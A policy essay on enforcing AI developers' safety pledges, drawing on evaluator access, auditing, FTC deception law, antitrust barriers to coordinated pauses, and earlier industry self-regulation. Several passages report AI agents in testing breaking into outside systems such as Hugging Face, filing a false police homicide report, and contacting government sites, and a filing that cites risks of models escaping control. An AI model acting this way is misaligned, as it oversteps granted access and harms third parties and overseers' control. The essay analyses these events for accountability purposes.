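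Anthropic's terms for METR come closer to the pledge. Anthropic's employees may share nearly everything with METR, and the company cannot forbid publication, though it can ask METR to redact information in predefined categories.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Mowshowitz objects that the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that the company limits whom they may speak to. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, but OpenAI agreed to a study of one training run. The four projects may well find faults in OpenAI's models, but none of them checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which it could break even if its models behaved well.

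Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed see the arrangements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. OpenAI describes the arrangements as a first phase and a way of meeting its commitments under the accord. It also says it intends to give Transluce broader access in early 2027. The wording of the pledge makes the dispute hard to settle because what employees can see varies widely from one to another.

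Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The confirmation requirement protects OpenAI from rumours, but a true report from a single employee may never reach the public as a result.

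### Who counts as an independent auditor

The accord calls for an "independent external auditor or evaluator" without naming suitable firms or setting a technical standard for the work, as the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains. An accounting firm, a security company or a non-profit laboratory could therefore qualify. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they may end up writing the standard that their own auditors apply to them.

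*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) calls for rules for auditors, partly to stop careless ones from undercutting those who do the work properly. Without such rules, a developer that only wants the "audited" label has a strong incentive to choose the cheapest and least demanding auditor.

Evaluators that are both expert and independent can be hard to find. Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, although the two companies had announced a joint business group in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Punto Informatico reports that Anthropic has a similar principle that evaluators should not, for example, own shares in the developer or receive funding from it. Accenture would fail that test, but Anthropic sorts its evaluators into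 three levels with different access and publication rights, and may not apply the same test to all of them.

Non-profits that fund their own work avoid this conflict of interest but still depend on the company for access. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the Trump administration was wary of many evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. A developer could cite those ties to avoid evaluation by its most demanding critics.

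Money can influence even an honest auditor's judgement. As a hypothetical example, suppose an auditor earns $3 million a year from a client it hopes to keep for another four years. If a harsh report has a 40 percent chance of ending the relationship, publishing it costs the auditor an expected $4.8 million, more than the year's fee. That pressure has little effect when the auditor counts how many people can copy a model's weights. It matters much more when the auditor judges whether controls are robust, because it can give the client the benefit of the doubt without stating anything false.

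The companies could reduce the pressure by no longer choosing their own auditors. AI developers could pay for audits through a common fund, like the one the steelmakers paid into at a dollar a ton, and a body outside their control could assign the auditors for fixed terms. A new auditor would need time to learn each company's systems, and the companies would have to trust people they had not picked with their most valuable secrets. Under the December timetable that CNA reported, each company chooses its own auditor.

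## What a broken promise costs an AI developer

The accord sets no penalty for a broken promise and does not require its signatories to publish their audits, as PYMNTS reports in *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. Any consequences of a breach therefore have to come from outside the agreement, for example from customers who leave or a regulator that sues.

The break-ins of 2026, in which AI agents being tested entered other organisations' systems without permission, give some idea of how much a broken promise harms a developer. They are imperfect evidence, since they happened before the accord and it is unclear whether they broke any earlier promise. But a break-in attracts far more attention than a skipped safety test. If a developer suffers little harm after a break-in, it has little to fear from a breach that fewer people notice.

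### What came to light, and when

In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, which had already raised the alarm. In September, it disclosed that its models had also made unexpected contact with several US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. OpenAI said the models saw only public information and did not compromise the systems (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

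In July, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide, and the company did not make this public until October, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Anthropic's agents had also tried to fill in visa forms on the State Department's website.

According to PYMNTS, some of the organisations whose systems the models entered never noticed the intrusions. A developer gets no bad publicity from an incident that nobody hears about, and such publicity falls hardest on the company that admits most. OpenAI and Anthropic deserve some credit for disclosing incidents they could have kept quiet, but a developer that cares only about its reputation might decide to look less hard for them.

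A duty to report reduces that advantage. In October, President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force, told all AI companies to report incidents immediately and fix the cause, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. Anthropic and OpenAI had sent some of their notices late, according to Infobae.

### Customers, staff and investors

Anthropic's customers did not leave in large numbers. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which included the summer of break-ins, was $16.8 billion, up 45 percent from the previous quarter. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers this growth slow by the company's standards. He attributes this mainly to stronger competing models and customers' dislike of some of Anthropic's models, and also mentions its data-retention terms. Revenue might have grown faster without the incidents, but any loss was too small to stand out. Most customers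 had suffered no harm, since the agents had broken into other people's systems.

A few large customers could put more pressure on Anthropic. *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (The New Republic, 2026) reports that two corporate clients account for about a fifth of the company's revenue. That share would have been roughly $3.4 billion in the third quarter. A client of that size could demand proof that Anthropic had kept its promises and leave if it wasn't satisfied. But it would have to care enough about safety to bear the cost of switching, and it would have to find a competitor with a better record.

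Employees can draw attention to a danger even when they can't stop it. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the "people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* describes how his post on X set off a wave of similar warnings. Within days Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. The timing suggests that Coxon had some influence, but he was objecting to the direction of the whole industry rather than to a broken promise. A developer that breaks a narrow promise, such as one about the length of a test, may not lose any employees.

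Investors could react on 26 October, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. It devoted 93 of the filing's 335 pages to risks, including AI escaping human control. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* nevertheless reports that analysts expected the company to be worth more than $1 trillion, and The New Republic gives estimates of up to $2 trillion. Investors may believe that Anthropic manages the danger better than its competitors. They may also reason that the profits would go to shareholders and the harm from a disaster to other people.

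A developer that sells shares faces a firmer sanction. Under US securities law, investors who buy newly issued shares can sue if the company's registration statement contains a material falsehood, so a false claim there about safety testing could be expensive. But the law requires a company to describe its risks, not to reduce them. A developer that warns investors that its models might resist shutdown has partly met that duty, even if it does nothing to reduce the risk.

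Anthropic also told investors that a serious incident at any developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A careless company would then bear only part of the damage it causes. A company can also suffer for caring about safety. Anthropic warned of "political backlash" over its stance on safety, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*.

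So far, pressure from competitors has done more to get AI developers to make promises than to keep them. Sam Altman soon matched Amodei's pledge to admit embedded evaluators, but OpenAI then settled on narrower terms than Anthropic did.

### Expulsion and contract claims

An industry body could expel a member that breaks its promises. A developer expelled from the Frontier Model Forum, for example, could lose the early warnings that members receive about attacks on their models. But without those warnings, a careless developer would be even less able to protect its models, which would also endanger the public.

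Expulsion can also be unlawful. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the US Supreme Court declined to treat a purchasing cooperative's expulsion of a shop as automatically unlawful, but indicated that it might be if the cooperative controlled something its members needed to compete. A safety association would therefore face the greatest legal risk when membership was valuable enough that losing it would harm a developer.

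A developer's promise to the public usually isn't an enforceable contract, because nobody has given the company anything in return. A hospital that buys access to a model can write the promise into the purchase agreement, for example by requiring an outside test before each update and a refund if the developer skips it. A court can then enforce the term, but the refund compensates the hospital, and a company that never signed the agreement can't rely on it.

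An injured outsider has to sue over the harm itself. On the day the White House released the accord, a legal non-profit in California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, according to Nautilus. Such a suit can make an accident costly whether or not the developer promised to prevent it, but it does nothing about a broken promise that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

### When a false promise becomes deception

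The strongest legal sanction for breaking the promise itself comes from section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anybody.

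Four days after the White House announced the 2023 commitments, a law firm's article, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), argued that the FTC could enforce them. The same reasoning applies to the 2026 accord. Its signatories made public statements about products they sell, and section 5 of the FTC Act covers such statements even if the document containing them has no penalty clause.

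Vague wording makes a case much harder to win. If the FTC accused a developer of lacking the "robust" controls it had promised, the developer would answer that it considers its controls robust. The FTC would then have to show what a reasonable customer understood by "robust", and a court might well dismiss the word as sales talk. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments, makes a similar point about the accord, whose signatories "believe" that each company "should" have controls. A government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement, the official argues, because nobody could prove such a statement false. By law, CFIUS agreements must be verifiable and enforceable.

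The dates that the signatories accepted in December give the FTC a more definite standard for checking developers' claims. If a developer advertised in February 2027 that its models were externally audited but had no auditor, the FTC could show that the claim was false. But a developer that missed the deadline and said so openly would have broken its promise without deceiving anyone. Deception law doesn't punish a company for weak safety measures unless it misleads people about them. For the same reason, the FTC would have little to charge when a company publicly withdraws a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its promise to pause.

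Leaving something out can sometimes count as deception too. In a policy statement it proposed in 2026, the FTC said that omissions and implied claims may mislead consumers about what an AI system is designed to do, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*. A developer that advertises its safety tests but omits a serious failure might therefore be at risk, even if everything it says is true.

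A first offence usually costs a company little money. In *AMG Capital Management* (2021), the Supreme Court took away the FTC's main way of winning money directly in court, and the agency generally can't fine a company for a first deception under section 5. Instead, the company usually settles by accepting a consent order, in which it agrees to stop the deception and submit to outside checks, often for 20 years. If it breaks the order, it can owe more than $50,000 for each violation.

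A consent order turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but only after the company has misled people. Facebook accepted one in 2012 over its privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. Anthropic would take about four weeks to earn that much at its third-quarter rate.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating AI companies. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for marketing materials and for documents about security incidents and safeguards, according to Curi. The marketing materials would let the FTC compare what the companies told customers with what they did. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An investigation is not a finding that anyone broke the law, and Infobae reports that the FTC had announced no formal action against either company by 4 November.

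Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, has said that the logs showed AI systems following instructions they had received, not acting on their own. If he is right, a developer will find it harder to blame its model. The FTC could also charge a developer with unfairness, which requires substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. That charge doesn't depend on a promise, so an FTC win would show that general law can be used against unsafe AI, but not that companies are bound by their pledges.

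Consumers can't sue under section 5, so enforcement depends on whether the FTC chooses to act. State laws slightly expand who can bring a case. On 14 October a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Their case also relies on deception, but it concerns people who use the product.

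### The restraint OpenAI chose

In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. That month it also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. The table separates these decisions from the consequences that others imposed or tried to impose.

| What happened in 2026 | Who decided | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in training and evaluation, September | OpenAI | Lost development time |
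| GPT-6.1 Astra held back, September | OpenAI | Lost sales, and perhaps customers |
| Lawsuit over Hugging Face, September | A legal non-profit | Legal fees, and more if it loses |
| Duty to report incidents, October | Federal task force | Faster reports and repairs |
| Demands for documents and testimony, October | FTC | Staff time, and possible legal action later |

OpenAI probably lost more in the short run from its own decisions than from anything outsiders did to it. These decisions are the best evidence from 2026 that a developer will restrain itself even when that sets it back. OpenAI gave up time that its competitors could use, whereas a company that cared only about staying ahead would have been tempted to fix the problem while training continued.

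OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. The agents that attacked Hugging Face later got into OpenAI's infrastructure, and few businesses want to buy a model that goes beyond its instructions. The government was watching too. These motives don't make the restraint less real, and they may well recur. But OpenAI paused after a run of accidents, the worst of which, by Altman's account, was still the attack in July. OpenAI also decides for itself when the danger has passed. A promise to pause is most useful when it makes a company stop before an accident, while its competitors continue.

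According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has told investors that it will not slow down alone, though it will accept embedded evaluators. This position is consistent with the policy it adopted in February, and it shifts attention to what the developers could do together.

### Why competitors can't simply punish one another

Competition law lets a developer respond to a rival's cheating by dropping its own precautions, because the developer makes that decision alone. That response endangers the public, but safer punishments usually require companies to act together. Nvidia, for example, signed the accord and sells the chips that other signatories use. If the signatories all agreed that Nvidia would stop supplying any developer that dismissed its auditor, the threat would be hard to ignore. But the agreement would also look like a boycott, which US courts often treat as illegal.

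Under section 1 of the Sherman Act, courts apply the rule of reason to most agreements between competitors, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A few kinds are illegal per se, which means a court condemns them without hearing the justification. Price-fixing is one, and agreements to limit output usually are too. A plaintiff in a per se case mainly has to prove that the agreement existed.

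Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* why a joint pause risks being ruled illegal per se. Developers that agree to stop training and releasing models are, in form, competitors agreeing to limit output. Even under the rule of reason, their reasons for pausing might not justify the agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition is good.

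Felstead applies this law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it. Other developers then pause work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how they commit themselves:

- If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. There is also little assurance that anyone will pause.
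- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tests the models and orders the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend. But one company's failed test still stops another company's work.
- If the developers sign an agreement with each other, they have the firmest commitment and the greatest risk of per se treatment.

A clear text, outside monitoring and a penalty for cheating make a promise binding. Felstead observes that a plaintiff would use the same features to prove that an illegal agreement existed and what its terms were. The steelmakers' cartel, with its written quotas and fines, would have given an American court all the evidence it needed.

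Losing such a case is expensive because courts triple the damages. As an invented example, suppose six developers agree to a six-month pause, and a court finds that the pause made subscriptions worth $2 a month less to each of 10 million customers. The customers lost $120 million over the six months, so the developers owe $360 million. State attorneys general can also sue, even if federal officials approve of the pause. Felstead argued in an earlier Lawfare article that the mere possibility of enforcement can deter cautious companies from cooperating.

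### A safety standard that a court might accept

Competitors may have more freedom to agree on what a safe product is than on when to stop making products. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court acknowledged that a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make certain things. But it said private safety standards can help competition if they are based on objective expert judgement and the procedure keeps members with a financial interest from biasing the result. The accord's signatories plan to write standards for themselves, so they would be wise to give independent experts real influence over the outcome.

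O'Keefe (2021), in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, looks to the law on professions for a safer way to self-regulate. Doctors and engineers have long had codes that forbid certain work. O'Keefe concludes that courts may judge such a code under the rule of reason if a professional body issues it, it doesn't directly affect prices or output, and it is meant to correct a market failure. In *California Dental Association* (1999), for example, the Supreme Court refused to condemn limits on dentists' advertising after only a brief look, because patients find it hard to judge claims about price and quality.

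An association of AI engineers could in the same way forbid its members to build unsafe AI. Engineers know much more than their customers about whether a model is safe, and banning unsafe models need not determine how many safe ones companies make. O'Keefe compares such a ban to medical codes that forbid unscientific treatment. In *Wilk* (1983), a federal appeals court declined to apply the per se rule to one of these codes, even though doctors had used it to shun chiropractors. O'Keefe considers the argument plausible but does not claim it would win.

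The argument leaves out the main reason for AI safety rules, which is the danger to people who aren't customers. O'Keefe notes that a court can count only benefits that reach consumers. A developer could therefore defend a standard by saying that customers can't recognise an unsafe model, but not by saying that a model its customers like might injure strangers. Felstead suggests that courts could change their approach if the danger were catastrophic, but a company would have to risk a lawsuit to find out.

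A professional code would also bind engineers, not the companies that employ them. People can build AI models without belonging to a professional body, so expelling a member would not stop that person from working. The code might still help an engineer who wanted to refuse a dangerous assignment, since the engineer could cite it in addition to a personal opinion.

### Whether developers need an exemption

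In 2023 a letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and tens of thousands of people signed it. Felstead recalls that no developer paused, and none could be confident that the others would. In 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

In September Amodei went further and called on the whole industry to slow down, which supporters called "pacing the frontier". He wanted the government to regulate all US frontier developers, with outside auditors and permanent embedded evaluators. He also wrote that the government would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026), by October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broader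 antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because both could protect them from new competitors. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules. Their concern is reasonable, because developers that agree on a pace can also preserve their current ranking, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a delay served safety or the leading companies.

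Several people with enforcement experience think existing law allows enough cooperation. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, invited developers with concerns to come and see him. Both statements appear in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said his company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it.

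This view is convincing when companies are discussing dangers. The FTC and the Justice Department said in a 2014 statement that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A developer that warns others about a new way to get round a model's safeguards is sharing similar information. But as Mondaq points out, the statement doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases, which a joint slowdown would involve. Kanter also says that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products. Each can be careful alone, but in Gan's model that reduced the risk much less than a common rule would.

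The fear of a lawsuit has some basis, since a public call for joint restraint can quickly become the subject of litigation. On 21 September, less than two weeks after Amodei's call, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. The suit does not prove that they coordinated, because companies may make similar public statements without any agreement, and each may lawfully decide on its own to slow down.

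Developers can reduce the uncertainty by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge a plan. ProMarket recommends this route for joint work on AI security, partly to keep a safety coalition from becoming a front for a cartel. Miller, a lawyer quoted in Law360's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also sees more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. But a favourable letter wouldn't stop subscribers or a state from suing.

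The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would give firmer protection to a narrower set of activities. The bill would exempt companies that exchange information in good faith, or make agreements, solely to deal with certain AI security risks. These include attempts to reconstruct a model's capabilities and attacks that use malicious code or manipulated data. Just Security supports the bill because researchers who find such a risk may need to warn other companies quickly, and waiting for lawyers can discourage them. A general pause would be much harder to fit into the exemption, because the danger there comes from the developers' own models rather than from attacks on them.

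Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop when their models cross specified capability thresholds, though he doesn't expect such a law soon. Companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. Until then, he writes, a developer's lawyers may have good reason to advise against joining a coordinated pause, even if the developers have worked out how to verify it.

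## What earlier industry safety programmes achieved

Antitrust law also limited Responsible Care, a safety programme that American chemical companies set up in the late 1980s. Their trade association required its members to take part, but had little power to punish companies that ignored the programme. Responsible Care is one of the most closely studied examples of self-regulation. American plants have to report their toxic emissions to the government, so researchers could compare members with companies that never joined.

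### Responsible Care without sanctions

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the American public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful firms suffered for the accidents of careless ones. Nash studied the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that they emerged only in industries that the public and the government distrusted or thought inherently unsafe.

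Members of the chemical association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. The codes prescribed procedures and left the results to each company. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

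One of the promises required members to make their safety policies public. To test it, a campaign group called the Public Interest Research Group telephoned 192 facilities in 1992 and asked nine questions about these policies. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that 58 percent responded and that 17 percent of those, or about 19 facilities, answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by other companies in the industry. When the group repeated its test two years later, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to give the information.

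King and Lenox measured pollution from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol, and compared each plant with plants of similar size that made similar products. In 1990 members tended to be larger and better known than non-members. They also tended to pollute more than other companies of their size and type.

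After Responsible Care began, the association's members cut their emissions more slowly than other companies, though the two groups had previously been cutting them at similar rates. From 1990 the other companies' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points and the members' by only about 2, after allowing for differences such as size. King and Lenox suggest that campaigners may have turned their attention to companies outside the programme. If so, Responsible Care did some good, but mainly by putting pressure on firms that had not joined.

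### Allowing for the choice to join

Companies choose whether to join, which can distort a comparison in either direction. The programme looks better than it is if the firms that join would have cleaned up anyway, and worse if they join because they are struggling to reduce pollution. King and Lenox tried to correct for this by comparing each company with itself before and after it joined or left. Members still did worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily explain it. However, few companies joined or left after 1990, so this comparison rests on few cases.

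Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, took another approach, using data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They looked for influences on a company's decision to join the programme that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical, which might join because regulators are pressing it to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Its Louisiana plant would then join too, although nothing there had changed. If many such plants go on to pollute more than similar plants outside the programme, the programme is a likely cause.

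By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent on average. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase from joining offset nearly four years of decline.

A simple comparison of trends makes the programme look more effective than it was. According to the draft, toxicity-weighted air pollution, adjusted for plant size, fell by 11.8 percent a year at members' plants between 1990 and 2000 and by 2.6 percent at other plants. An association could have published those figures as proof of success, even though members started out dirtier than similar firms and dirty plants tended to improve faster whether or not they belonged to the programme.

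The more careful estimate also has weaknesses. It assumes that pressure on the New Jersey plant does not directly change pollution in Louisiana. If Dow responded by moving its dirtiest production to Louisiana, the estimate would wrongly attribute the increase to Responsible Care. If Dow installed cleaner technology at both plants, the estimate would make the programme look better than it was. Companies also report their own emissions, and King and Lenox note that members may have reported more cautiously or accurately, which could explain some of the apparent increase.

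The results for accidents were much more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69 percent reduction. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the reduction was only 0.66 per 100.

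They also estimated a fall of 5.75 per 100 in accidents that involved process safety or violations of the programme's codes. Accidents in this narrower group cannot fall by more than accidents overall unless other kinds become more common, so the exact sizes deserve little weight, but each estimate points to fewer accidents.

Pollution and accidents may have moved in different directions because they harm different people. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, injures its workers and stops production, whereas a steady release of toxic gas mostly harms the neighbours. Members could benefit from learning from one another how to prevent explosions, but the programme gave them no comparable reason to spend money on cleaner air.

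Even the safety benefit may have been temporary. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues ran a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in members' accidents. They suggest that only the early members improved, or that the rest of the industry caught up.

### What outside certification changed

In 2002 the association decided that independent auditors should certify every member. Certification became compulsory in 2005. Members had to be certified by the end of 2007 and recertified every three years. King wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had helped the programme to "achieve its promise". But later evaluations suggest that the reform achieved rather little.

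The studies compare how members' emissions changed after 2005 with how non-members' emissions changed over the same period. Suppose members' emissions fall from 100 to 80 and non-members' from 70 to 50 (invented figures). Emissions fell by 20 in both groups, so the comparison gives no evidence that certification helped, even though members' plants are cleaner than before.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, applied this method to 821 plants and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either. Neither result changed when the researchers tried to correct for the fact that firms chose whether to join.

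| Study | Period and sample | Comparison | Result for members |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 1987–1996, 3,606 plants | Non-members of similar size and type | Slower reduction in pollution |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 1988–2001, 3,278 plants | Similar plants outside, corrected for the choice to join | Pollution 15.9 percent higher |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 1988–2001, 2,963 plants | Similar plants outside, by two methods | 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year |
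| Vidovic and colleagues | 1996–2010, 821 plants | Non-members, before and after certification | No significant change in emissions |
| Li and colleagues | 1996–2010, 1,136 plants | Non-members, before and after certification | No significant change in accidents |

The failure to find an effect does not prove that there was none, since large year-to-year swings in emissions could hide a small improvement. But certification might have failed because the standard did not require any particular level of emissions. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, a preliminary draft, explain that auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and pursuing goals. A company could therefore pass with modest goals and well-kept records.

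Government rules had also expanded, from covering 13 percent of Responsible Care's requirements for its members in 1988 to covering 75 percent by 2002. Companies outside the programme therefore had to do much of the same work, so certification could make less difference.

Responsible Care did better at protecting the industry's reputation. Barnett and King find that the programme reduced how much one member's problems harmed other firms in the industry. This helped the companies, but it also weakened one of their reasons for policing each other, because a careless member's accident harmed the others less.

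### Which firms join and which keep their word

Lenox and Nash (2003) looked for the same pattern in four American trade association programmes, in chemicals, chemical distribution, textiles, and forestry and paper. In the chemical industry, heavier polluters were more likely to be members. In forestry, where the association had expelled companies for not complying with its code, members tended to be cleaner than non-members. This fits the theory that careless firms join for the label when the association is unlikely to expel them. With only four programmes, though, some other difference between the industries could explain the contrast. For instance, buyers of paper may have cared more about how their suppliers behaved than buyers of industrial solvents did.

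A firm's past record also helps to predict whether it will keep a promise to police itself. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations, and some of these companies commit to continuing to police themselves. In a study by Michael Toffel and Jodi Short, described in Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008), facilities that made this commitment had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators inspected them less. But the study found evidence of these effects only at facilities with clean records.

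Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when commitments to self-regulate lead to real changes, using data on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to do so when they had committed under an explicit threat of punishment, perhaps because their managers had only wanted the threat to go away.

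These results complicate the case for threatening regulation to obtain promises. A threat may lead many firms to sign with little intention of changing, while regular inspection does more to make firms keep their promises. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement that deters violations. The results also give regulators a reason to be careful about rewarding a promise with fewer inspections, since inspections help make firms keep it.

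### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors for foreign clothing brands had visited factories in the building earlier, but their reports had not led anyone to make it safe. Within weeks, brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. No law required brands to sign, but those that did took on five years of duties that the unions could enforce. More than 200 companies, many of them European, eventually joined.

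The Accord worked as follows:

1. Independent engineers inspected about 1,600 factories for structural, fire and electrical hazards.
2. The Accord published the findings for each factory, along with a list of repairs and deadlines.
3. Brands had to agree on commercial terms that would let their suppliers afford the repairs.
4. If a factory still refused to make repairs after warnings, every signatory had to stop buying from it.
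5. If the unions thought a brand had failed in its duties, they could take the complaint to a committee on which brands and unions had equal numbers of seats, and from there to binding arbitration.

By 2020 the Accord had barred more than 100 factories from supplying the brands that had signed it. A factory might have been able to replace one customer, but losing all the signatories at once could ruin it. The sanction for brands depended on public law, because a union that won an arbitration award against a brand could ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce it.

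When the first five years ended in 2018, factories had fixed about 85 percent of the hazards that engineers found in the original inspections, and the figure later passed 90 percent. But most factories missed their original deadlines, and expensive work such as installing fire alarms and strengthening columns often came last. These percentages can overstate how much of the danger was removed, because a missing exit sign and an overloaded column each count as one hazard.

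The unions used the arbitration clause twice, bringing cases in 2016 at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague against two brands whose names remained confidential. They accused the brands of failing to make suppliers carry out repairs on time and failing to help make them affordable. The tribunal decided in 2017 that it could hear the claims, and both brands then settled. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, of which $2 million went towards repairs at more than 150 factories, an average of at most about $13,000 each.

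The tribunal never ruled on whether either brand had broken its promise. But the unions obtained money from a company under a safety agreement it had joined voluntarily, which nobody could have done under Responsible Care. The claimants were international union federations with lawyers and access to the factory records, and they still needed more than a year to reach a settlement.

### The Alliance, a looser rival

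Walmart, Gap and other North American companies declined to sign the Accord, largely because of the legal liability. In July 2013 they founded the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which also inspected factories, published results and suspended suppliers that did not make repairs. Unions had no equal share in running the Alliance and, because they were not parties to it, could not take a brand to arbitration for breaking its promises.

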